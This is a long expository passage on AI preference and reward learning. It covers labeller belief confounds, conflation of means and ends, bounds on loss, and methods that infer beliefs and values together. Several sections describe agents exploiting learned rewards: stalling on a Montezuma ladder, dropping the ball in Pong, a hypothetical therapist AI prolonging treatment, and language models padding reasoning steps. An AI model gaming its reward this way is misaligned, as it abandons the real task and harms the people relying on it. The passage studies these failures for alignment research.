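Strictly speaking, a confounder is a common cause. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who write their own questions for a language model. Experts ask about niche topics, so they get replies full of jargon, and they also like such replies more than other people do. Their expertise affects both which replies they see and how they judge them. A model trained without data on who the experts are may overestimate how much everyone else likes jargon.

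A belief that someone already holds can play the same part. A person who thinks a food additive is dangerous is more likely to ask about its risks, and also more likely to prefer the reply that warns about them. But a belief that someone forms from the options can't have influenced which options they saw. With arrows for causes, the two cases look like this:

- An earlier belief → the options shown, and the same belief → the answer.
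- The options shown → a new belief → the answer.

In the second case the belief is a mediator, like the slip rating in the Elfie experiment. In both cases the options also affect the answer through the labeller's values, and this is the effect the learner is meant to estimate. The learner has data only on how answers vary with the options, and that variation combines the effect of values with the effect of the belief. Both kinds of belief can therefore bias an estimate of value. According to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), mediation and confounding are statistically identical, and researchers can tell them apart only on conceptual grounds.

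A developer trying to remove the bias can assign prompts to labellers at random, which breaks the link between a labeller's earlier beliefs and the options they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the benefit with labellers who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each kind of labeller saw only the matching kind of prompt, all three reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts.

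Random assignment does not correct for a belief that the options themselves create. Suppose a developer shows cliff routes to labellers chosen at random, and everyone who sees one pictures the drop and becomes alarmed. The data contain no confounder in the strict sense and correctly predict what people will pick when they see such routes, but they still give the wrong value of $C$.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use "confound" more loosely, for any case in which a label reflects the labeller's state rather than a stable judgement about the replies. The looser sense is more useful when training a learner to recover values, because it covers both kinds of belief.

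### Why agreement between labellers is weak evidence

Developers often check data quality by measuring how often labellers agree. Low agreement can reveal carelessness or real differences in taste, but high agreement does not show that the labellers' beliefs are true. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, notes that labellers may all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken.

The table compares two replies with $\beta$ set to 1, and the replies have equal value in every row but the last. The first two rows assume normally distributed belief errors with a standard deviation of 2. The third assumes that one false belief makes the same reply seem better by 2 to everyone. The last row assumes that this reply really is better by 2 and that nobody holds a false belief.

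| Source of the apparent lead | One person gives the same answer twice | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| A new error each time | 50% | 50% |
| A lasting error that differs between people | 70% | 50% |
| A false belief that everyone shares | 79% | 79% |
| A real difference in value | 79% | 79% |

The last two rows are identical, so no measure of agreement could tell them apart. Filtering the data for agreement might make matters worse. If nine labellers in ten wrongly think the cliff path is dangerous, a filter that removes people who often disagree with the majority will remove the ones who know the path is safe.

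Even an uncommon false belief can have an effect that doesn't average out. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, something affects 20% of the answers, and in those answers people are 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of reply. Replies of that kind would otherwise have won half their comparisons, but now they win 53%. The learned lead is about 0.12, which is small but appears in every comparison of the same kind.

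### Data that could tell the cases apart

Picks alone aren't enough to separate people's values from their beliefs. Xing proves that any set of values can fit the picks exactly if we assume the right default tendencies, such as a liking for familiar formats. Mistaken beliefs could have the same effect. A developer therefore needs either data beyond the picks or a justified assumption about what people believe.

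Repeated queries are the easiest to collect. If people often change their answers to the same question, the developer can estimate the size of the passing errors and correct for the shrinkage they cause. Asking different people as well would show how much of the remaining error is personal, as in the second row of the table. Repeating a query cannot reveal a belief that everyone shares, and people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

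Existing data can also show whether a single set of scores fits the answers. If one does, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes comparing language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. About 4.2% of the variation in the leads didn't fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). Either uneven attention or pooling people with different tastes could explain the excess. Passing the test would not rule out a confound, because the leads still add up if a false belief adds a fixed amount to the score of every reply with citations.

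To check whether labellers' errors follow particular features, a developer needs some questions with known answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that bias is hard to measure without a reference, and suggests comparing people's feedback with examples that already have trustworthy labels. A developer could show labellers pairs of replies in which one contains a known mistake, and ask which is more accurate. If they pick the wrong reply more often when it is longer or has more citations, their errors follow those features. Asking about accuracy limits the influence of their tastes. But people may make different errors on questions that nobody has checked.

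To test how beliefs affect preferences, a developer can tell a random half of the labellers the truth about some feature, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone the same preference queries. On the cliff path, people who learn and accept that $p$ is 0.02 would switch routes when the cliff saves 2 minutes, and the rest would switch at 20. The 18-minute gap comes from the false belief. By repeating this for other features, the developer could estimate $g$, the part of each weight that comes from false beliefs. If the information changed individual answers but left the average lead unchanged for every combination of features, the belief errors would meet the first condition for noise.

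To show how wrong people's ordinary beliefs are, an experiment needs a group that gets no information. Shaheen and colleagues told everyone something about the ground, so their experiment can't show this. Dandekar and colleagues included an unprimed group, but their videos showed good or bad driving, not the true ability of a particular car.

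## How much harm a small mixture does once a system optimises for it

A learner's biased estimates do no harm until a system starts to maximise them. If the bias is slight, the system might behave slightly worse than it should, or it might do something that nobody would have chosen. Two theoretical results seem to conflict on this. One gives a task in which a small mixture of belief and value leads to the worst possible behaviour, while the other shows that the loss is at most proportional to the belief error.

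### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she does this only to stay healthy, an assistant that infers that she likes vegetables will cook more of them, even though she might much prefer a healthier ice cream.

They call the underlying mistake conflation. A learned reward function conflates if it credits a state (a situation the agent can be in) for what it is expected to lead to as well as for what it is worth in itself. They define it as a blend:

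$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward of a state and $V^*$ is its continuation value for someone who predicts the future correctly and expects the agent to act as well as possible. The tasks never end, so $V^*$ measures only how far future rewards exceed the long-run average. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the logit choice model. Adding a constant to $\hat{r}$ or rescaling it doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

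Their main example has three states:

- The common state is worth 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability at each step, say 1 in 100, and then reaches the middle state.
- The middle state costs 1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal, which always works.
- The goal is worth a lot, say 20. The agent then always returns to the common state.

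The right policy is to keep moving. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to stop in the middle state and lose 1 at every step.

Suppose a learned reward function is right about the common state and the goal, but gives the middle state 1 instead of −1. Under this function, a round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. A system that maximises this function will therefore stay in the middle state, where the true reward is −1 per step. The same would happen if the function gave the middle state any reward above about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward at the goal.

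The middle state is one step from the goal, so its continuation value is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state. A $\beta$ of about 0.10 raises the middle state's learned reward from −1 to 1, but the worst policy looks best once $\beta$ passes about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed $\beta$ above zero leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. The threshold for $\beta$ is roughly $q + 1/M$ for small $q$ and large $M$, where $q$ is the chance of leaving the common state and $M$ is the reward at the goal. With a goal worth 1,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving, a $\beta$ of about 0.002 would make the worst policy look best.

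The table shows how much the result depends on the slow return to the goal, which is worth 20 in every row.

| Chance per step of leaving the common state | Average reward of the right policy | $\beta$ above which the worst policy looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.58 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 2 | 4.75 | 0.63 |
| Certain | 6.33 | none |

All of this happens even though the beliefs in the mixture are correct. The middle state does lead to the goal, and a person who likes to see the agent there is not mistaken. On the cliff path, a learner could fix its estimate by finding out that the walker had the wrong $p$, but here there is no false belief to correct. A query that makes people think harder about where each option leads could therefore increase the harm, even if the beliefs they form are true.

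### How ordinary comparisons produce the blend

Marklund and colleagues also show how a learner could arrive at such a reward function. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by the continuation value of the state it leads to, but the learner assumes they count only the rewards in the states shown. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward of each state equals its continuation value plus a constant. This is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). In the example with a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the common state, optimising this learned reward produces the worst policy whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

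The learned reward function still predicts people's answers perfectly. In the middle state, a person prefers moving to the goal over staying by about 1.19, and the learned rewards differ by the same amount. But the system adds rewards up over time. If the common state's reward is set to zero, the system can collect 18.6 at every step by staying, or 19.8 once by moving to the goal and then nothing for about 100 steps. It therefore stays, although the person would have told it to move.

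Marklund and Van Roy's 2024 choice model is meant to prevent this by estimating $V$ separately. With the standard model, the learned reward would mix reward and continuation value less completely if trajectories were longer. Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm in that case too, but their theorem about learning covers only single steps. They also acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact blends of $r$ and $V^*$. Their result about small values of $\beta$ applies only to the three-state example.

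### The agent on the ladder

The standard illustration comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, learned a reward function from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. They then froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Ibarz and colleagues added this game to the earlier set of games, though Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, credits the case to a 2017 paper.

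Marklund and colleagues interpret the case as conflation because the learned reward was high while the agent climbed, but that may not be the whole explanation. In most of these experiments, apparently including this one, a program compared the clips by the game's true reward, so the labels contained no human expectations about what would happen next. Ibarz and colleagues point out that agents can exploit a reward function with slightly mistimed rewards. A network that can't isolate the exact moment that earned the points may also assign reward to the moments just before it.

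Their experiments with human labellers are better evidence that people's expectations can cause the problem. Although the labellers were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, in Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. They also seemed to favour clips in which the agent explored in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

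Persistent failures appeared only when the researchers stopped collecting comparisons. If labelling continues during training, labellers can mark down the stalling once it becomes common. This is a useful safeguard in a video game, where stalling is easy to see and does no damage in the meantime.

### A limit on the loss

Dandekar and colleagues prove a more reassuring result. If a labeller's beliefs about the trained agent lead them to misjudge the worth of one action in one state by $\delta$, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most

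$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, so when $\gamma$ is close to 1, distant rewards matter nearly as much as immediate ones.

Suppose the best action in some state is worth 5 and another is worth 4. A labeller who overrates the second action by 0.9 still prefers the best one, so the mistake does no harm. But if the labeller overrates it by 1.5, they prefer the wrong action, and the agent loses 1 whenever it reaches that state. In the worst case, the agent is in that state at every step, and its discounted losses add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent loses 100, while the upper bound for an error of 1.5 is 150.

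The proof makes several assumptions:

- The labeller compares a finite number of pairs of single steps and always picks the option they believe is better.
- The agent stores a separate choice for each state, so a mistake in one state cannot spread to others.
- Training produces an agent that follows every one of the labeller's preferences.

The loss is also measured against the best agent that any answers to the same queries could have produced, so if the queries were badly chosen, the agent could be within the limit and still perform poorly.

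At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on the loss is $100\delta$, so a small error could still cause a large loss. Dandekar and colleagues give a tighter limit that accounts for how often the agent visits the state. If the state accounts for only 1% of the agent's discounted time, the limit falls from $100\delta$ to $\delta$. A belief error about a rare situation therefore matters much less than one about a situation the agent constantly faces.

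The paper extends the limit to several errors by using the largest one, but this can fail when two errors affect the same state. A labeller who underrates the best action by 1 and overrates another by 1 may prefer the second action even when it is almost 2 worse. A safer limit for the general case is $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

### Simulated labellers with the wrong idea of the agent

Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. At each step, the agent had a fixed chance of acting at random. A simulated labeller compared routes using a belief about that chance, which could be wrong, and assumed that the agent would otherwise act as well as possible. The table gives the average return of the trained agents, with results in bold where the labeller's belief was correct.

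| Labeller's belief about the chance of a random action | True chance 0 | True chance 0.1 | True chance 0.3 | True chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The matched belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. An unreliable agent whose labeller thought it was flawless learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. Excessive caution also lowered the return of a flawless agent, from 7.92 to 3.49, when the labeller thought it had a 10% chance of acting at random.

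The exception is the column where the agent's true chance of acting at random was 0.1. A labeller who wrongly believed that the agent never acted at random produced a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for a labeller with the correct belief. The 95% intervals are only about 0.15 to 0.17 either side, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained agent and also describe it as an accurate belief about the agent, but in this column the accurate belief did not lead to the best agent.

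Returns did not fall steadily as beliefs became less accurate. When the agent was flawless, believing it had a 50% chance of acting randomly did less damage than believing it had a 30% chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but it means a developer can't predict the loss from the size of a belief error. The simulations used a $\gamma$ of 0.7, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ only about 3.3, so they provide little evidence about tasks in which small losses build up over hundreds of steps.

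### Why both results can be true

If the labeller has no false beliefs, $\delta$ is zero, and so is Dandekar and colleagues' limit on the loss. Yet in the three-state example, correct beliefs lead to the worst policy. The results differ because the two systems use the answers differently. Dandekar and colleagues assume that the agent does what the labeller prefers in each state, so in the middle state it would move on to the goal. The system that Marklund and colleagues describe treats the answers as evidence about rewards, adds those rewards up, and does the opposite of what the labeller prefers.

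*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a case between these two. It assumes that people judge each action by its advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. In the middle state, moving has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of about −1.19. An agent that treats advantages as rewards and adds them up will still act correctly, because the right policy totals 0 and any mistake makes the total negative. Advantage depends on expectations about the future as much as $V^*$ does, but an agent can't keep collecting it by staying in a promising state.

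This protection weakens when a learner estimates the advantages with errors. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't reveal whether all the learned rewards are too high by the same amount. If they are, a loop may seem to earn a little reward each time round, and the agent will keep circling instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. Treating the learned advantages as rewards changed performance in 75 of them. In 73 of those, performance changed in the direction they had predicted from whether the best loop seemed to earn or lose reward.

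The two results also measure error on different scales. A $\beta$ of only 0.10 changes the reward of the middle state by 2, more than ten times what the right policy earns per step. The system then loses about 1.19 per step, less than the error in the reward. Conflation looks so destructive in this example partly because $\beta$ expresses the error as a share of a large future reward.

### What makes a small mixture dangerous

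Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task sensitive to conflation. The agent can reach the most rewarding states only rarely, and it can return without limit to a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. If the learned reward function credits each short success, the therapist can collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

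The weight the agent gives to future rewards also matters. Suppose the agent is already in the middle state, which again has a learned reward of 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, staying seems to be worth 20 in total and moving on about 23, so the agent moves on, as the person wants. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, staying seems to be worth 100 and moving on only about 41, so the agent stays, and the same error becomes harmful just because the agent plans further ahead.

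In 2023, Knox and colleagues noted that developers of language models usually treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. Training then doesn't reward the system for repeatedly collecting credit for a promising situation, although the system can still favour a reply for the wrong reasons. The risk returns when training adds up rewards over many steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for each reasoning step, based on human judgements of which steps were correct. When they added up the rewards, the models learned to write introductory thinking steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. Scoring each solution by its worst step largely prevented this. The human judgements were about correctness, not future success, so this isn't strictly conflation, but the models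 exploited credit for intermediate steps in much the same way.

Rewarding progress is another solution. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes software agents that are rewarded for the change in a progress score from one step to the next, so looking at the same files again earns nothing. In the three-state example, an agent would get credit for reaching the middle state but none for staying there, and it would still lose 1 per step under the true reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this kind to the true reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But a designer must keep the progress score separate from the true reward, and a reward function learned from comparisons may already contain both.

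## Methods that infer beliefs and values together

A learner that explains a person's answers by their values alone may treat a situation as valuable in itself when the person values it for what it leads to. It may also attribute answers based on a false belief about a cliff to a fear of falling. Several methods instead estimate beliefs and values together, but each relies on assumptions about how people think that the answers alone can't confirm.

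### Why answers alone are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns it into actions. The planner contains all the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses of reasoning. Even complete data on what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. For example, the planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

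The walker who takes the inland path may dislike falling and plan sensibly, or may want to fall and plan perversely, always doing the opposite of what would make them fall. Asking them wouldn't help, because their answer is also behaviour, and the perverse planner would also say "I don't want to fall."

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that their only goal at each moment is to do whatever they do. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, one on the reward function and one in the planner.

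These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann make a good case, though not a proof, that the explanation we would accept is longer than the useless ones. A realistic account of human error has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

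Without any assumptions about the planner, a system can't even guarantee a low loss. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour is at least half the largest loss possible.

Yet people often infer each other's aims and agree about them, as many did when explaining the diner's walk to the vegetarian café. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

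An obvious assumption to try is that people do the best they can given what they believe. This rules out the perverse planner, but it still leaves more than one explanation for why a walker goes inland. A walker who wants to fall and wrongly believes that the drop is on the inland path will also go that way.

Decision theory has a similar problem, known as state-dependent utility. In Leonard Savage's theory, a person whose choices between gambles obey certain axioms acts as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility. But the choices determine those probabilities only if we assume a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning \$10 if it rains and winning \$10 if it stays dry. They seem to think the chance of rain is 50%. But if they need a taxi when it rains, and \$10 is therefore worth twice as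 much to them, their indifference implies they put the chance of rain at one third.

In general, let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(x,s)$ the worth of prize $x$ in that state. For any positive numbers $k(s)$,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x_s,s) = \sum_s \big[p(s)\,k(s)\big]\left[\frac{u(x_s,s)}{k(s)}\right]$$

Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't change how the person ranks the gambles, so both versions predict the same choices. This is the same problem as the cliff path's $pC$, but with a separate product for each state. A learner therefore can't infer people's beliefs from their bets and then use those beliefs to find their values, unless it already knows how much the stakes are worth to them in each state.

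### Adding a continuation value

Marklund and Van Roy, whose method estimates a continuation value alongside the rewards, compare three scores that a person might use to judge a trajectory:

| Score | Formula | What the person counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | the rewards within the trajectory |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \left[Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\right]$ | how each action compares with the best one available |
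| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | the rewards, plus the continuation value of the final state |

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_T$ is the final state. $V_*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from $s_t$ if the agent acts optimally. $Q_*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected total reward from $s_t$ if the agent takes action $a_t$ first and then acts optimally.

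In the example of the robot and the treasure, suppose the treasure is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. Trajectory A takes one step to the left edge, and trajectory B takes two steps and ends three steps from the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around may believe the left edge is one step from the treasure, so that A's final position has a continuation value of 9. Someone who thinks the edge is a dead end may believe the treasure is six steps away, so that the same position has a value of 4. Both agree that B's final position is worth 7. After subtracting the steps already taken, the first person scores A at 8 and B at 5, while the second scores A at 3 and B at 5. The first therefore prefers A and the second prefers B, although they have the same reward function.

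A learner can separate $r$ from $V$ because rewards count at every step and $V$ counts only once. In the three-state task, where a system stalled in the middle state, a person could compare staying there for one step with staying for two. Both trajectories end in the middle state, so $V$ is the same for both, and the person prefers the shorter one because the extra step is a waste. The learner can tell from this that the middle state is bad in itself, even though the person likes to see the agent reach it. Given unlimited answers from someone who expects the agent to follow the right policy, the learner would estimate rewards of −0.19 for the common state, −1.19 for the middle state and 19.81 for the goal. These are the true rewards minus the average reward of 0.19 per step. A system trained on the estimates would move on to the goal.

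### What the alignment theorem requires

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works whenever two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole futures, including gambles between futures. The second is that the person imagines how every trajectory would continue using the same beliefs about how the environment works, $P$, and how the agent will behave, $\pi$. That is, the person prefers trajectory $h$ to trajectory $h'$ exactly when they would prefer the future that starts with $h$ and continues according to $\pi$ and $P$ to the one that starts with $h'$ and continues in the same way.

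If both axioms hold, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's preferences between trajectories. In every such pair, $r$ also represents their preferences between whole futures. A learner that fits all the answers therefore learns the right values, however mistaken $\pi$ and $P$ are.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since the axioms are normative assumptions of the kind they call for. Comparisons also have an advantage over watching people act. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a trajectory shows outcomes as well as actions, so the person can judge whether it meets their goals. Their judgment of a trajectory that ends in a fall can reveal how bad they consider a fall, however likely they think falling is.

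The second axiom is a strong assumption, because it fails if a trajectory changes the person's idea of the environment, for example by showing the robot pass through a wall. It also requires the trajectory to have only a temporary effect on the future the person imagines, so that the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where the trajectory ended. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who thinks one trajectory ends in a permanent disaster and another doesn't, a limitation that matters for a method meant to make AI systems safer.

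The theorem also assumes that the learner describes situations using the same states that the person cares about. Van Roy lists this as an open challenge, because people may keep track of a situation using their own states and attach rewards to those. The learner would then have to infer both the person's states and what each is worth.

### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Both gave that corner a reward of 1 and every other square 0. Both also expected the robot to get closer to the goal 90% of the time and stay put otherwise. But one thought the robot could leave through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high continuation value on the other corners too.

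Each simulated person compared short random trajectories according to the logit choice model, with the bootstrapped return as the score. The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. To make the task harder, the researchers left out pairs that ended on the same square. The typical error then fell to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 for each square of a tiny grid. The simulated people chose by exactly the rule that the learner assumed, so the experiment didn't test whether real people choose this way.

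Multiplying the continuation values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning. This is because, in the logit model, an answer's information about a small difference in reward is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of picking one of the options. If the continuation values are equal and the rewards are close, $P$ is about 0.5 and the product is about 0.25. If one option leads by 4 points because of its continuation value, $P$ is about 0.98 and the product is about 0.018, so the learner needs about 14 times as many answers.

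When both trajectories end in the same state, the continuation values cancel, so even a learner that ignores $V$ can safely use these pairs. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning should have no preference between two lines of play that lead to the same position, even if only one includes a flashy attack. Marklund and Van Roy found that using only pairs with the same end state sped up learning, especially when the continuation values were large.

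Pairs of trajectories that end in the same state are easy to construct on a grid, but two replies from a language model rarely leave a conversation in the same state. A shared ending also doesn't help with mistakes about what happens within each trajectory.

### When people judge the decision instead of the result

The next table shows whether a learner with unlimited data of the right kind would recover the person's values, according to Marklund and Van Roy.

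| What the person goes by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped learner does at least as well as the others in every row. It handles people who count only the rewards they see, because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere.

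A learner that assumes the person judges trajectories by partial return can go wrong even if the person's expectations are accurate. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth 0.5. In one pair, the trajectory with the first action ends in a state with a continuation value of 1, while the trajectory with the second ends in a state with a continuation value of −1. The person prefers the first trajectory because its total is 1 and the other's is −0.5. If this pair comes up often enough, the learner will rank the worse action higher. Its conclusions therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose.

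All three learners fail when the person judges by cumulative advantage and has false beliefs. For example, a robot at the left edge of the grid might push against the wall and go nowhere. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return sees a wasted step, but someone who judges by cumulative advantage and thinks the grid wraps around gives the move the highest possible score, because they believe it was the best one. A system trained on such answers will keep pushing against the wall.

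People might judge by cumulative advantage if a developer asked them to grade the robot's decisions, much as a coach may praise a good pass that an opponent happened to intercept. Evidence that people look ahead when they compare trajectories doesn't show whether they use cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return, because both depend on expectations about the future.

### When people misread what they see

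A continuation value can't correct a mistake about the trajectory itself. In one well-known case, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. If we know that the person thought they saw a grasp, we can infer that they value grasping.

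Lang and Forré build on a 2024 model in which a belief assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. They consider such detailed beliefs unrealistic for people, so they describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. Let $R_i$ be the worth of feature $i$ to the person, $\lambda_i$ its true strength in a sequence and $\epsilon_i$ the strength the person believes it has. The sequence is really worth $\sum_i \lambda_i R_i$, but the person scores it as $\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$. If each $\epsilon_i$ is known, a learner can use the scores to solve for the $R_i$, then combine them with the true strengths to calculate what the sequence is really worth.

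Two features are enough to show what can remain unknown. Suppose a labeller values accuracy at 3 points per unit and a confident tone at 1. They can't check the facts, so they assume that each reply is as accurate as it sounds:

| Reply | Believed accuracy | Believed confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A learner can tell from the scores that the two features are worth 4 together, but not how to divide the 4. Values of 3 for accuracy and 1 for confidence fit the scores, but so do −2 and 6. A learner that settled on −2 and 6 would score a reply with an accuracy strength of 0 and a confidence strength of 3 at 18, when its true value is 3. More replies in which the two features seem equal would not help.

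One more reply could settle how much the labeller values confidence and accuracy. If they believe the reply is confident (2 units) but entirely inaccurate, they will score it at 2, so confidence must be worth 1 and accuracy 3. The labeller doesn't have to be right about the reply, because the calculation uses only what they believe about it.

Lang and Forré prove the general version. The remaining ambiguity comes from changes to the $R_i$ that don't alter any observation's score. It disappears if combinations of the believed feature lists can reproduce the true feature list of every possible trajectory. It is also harmless if the features that the labeller never sees separately also never occur separately in reality.

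In another of the paper's examples, someone reviews four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in the only block that has one. Since the reviewer never believes they are looking at a flaw, their feedback is compatible with a reward function that favors flaws. Adding a block in which they spot a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one. For the method to work, people must at least sometimes believe they are seeing each kind of problem, but they don't have to catch every instance.

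Background knowledge can replace some observations. If we knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons just as much, a learner could infer how a child feels about four story features from three stories instead of four. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, this knowledge would have to come from outside the child's feedback.

### Belief models that only have to cover the true one

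It is hard to know exactly which features a person has in mind and how they misread each observation. A careless choice of features can also assume the answer. For example, a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but specifying it requires already knowing how good every trajectory is. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to determine than the values themselves.

Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other can. If a model covers the true one and has no ambiguity of its own, any values that fit the feedback under that model will rank trajectories correctly. The learner needs features rich enough to express the person's features, but doesn't need to know what those are.

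Richer models tend to be more ambiguous. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that moves around a small grid and can press a button. The evaluator cannot tell some movements from their mirror images, and values mirror-image positions equally. A model with this symmetry built in covers the evaluator's true model and leaves no ambiguity. A broader model that lets mirror-image positions differ in value also covers the true one, but it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. These rewards cancel out in everything the evaluator sees, so no feedback could reveal the mistake.

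For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large neural network as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, a developer might prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The developer would train a simple linear scorer to predict the feedback from those representations, then attach the scorer to the full network. This approach depends on the imitation missing the same things people miss. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it.

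The theory also assumes that people give exact scores, but comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. That is harmless if every trajectory has the same total amount of features, but Lang and Forré note that neural networks typically don't meet this condition, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Estimating how people think the world works

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) estimates a person's values together with their beliefs about what a robot's actions do. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. A learner that assumes the owner knows how the robot works may conclude that the owner doesn't care whether the robot gets stuck.

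The method starts with a set of the robot's behaviours and the person's ratings of them. The learner knows how the robot really works. It assumes that the person imagines the best policy for the robot, given their own values and beliefs, and rates each behaviour by how closely it matches:

$$\text{rating} = \text{highest rating} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

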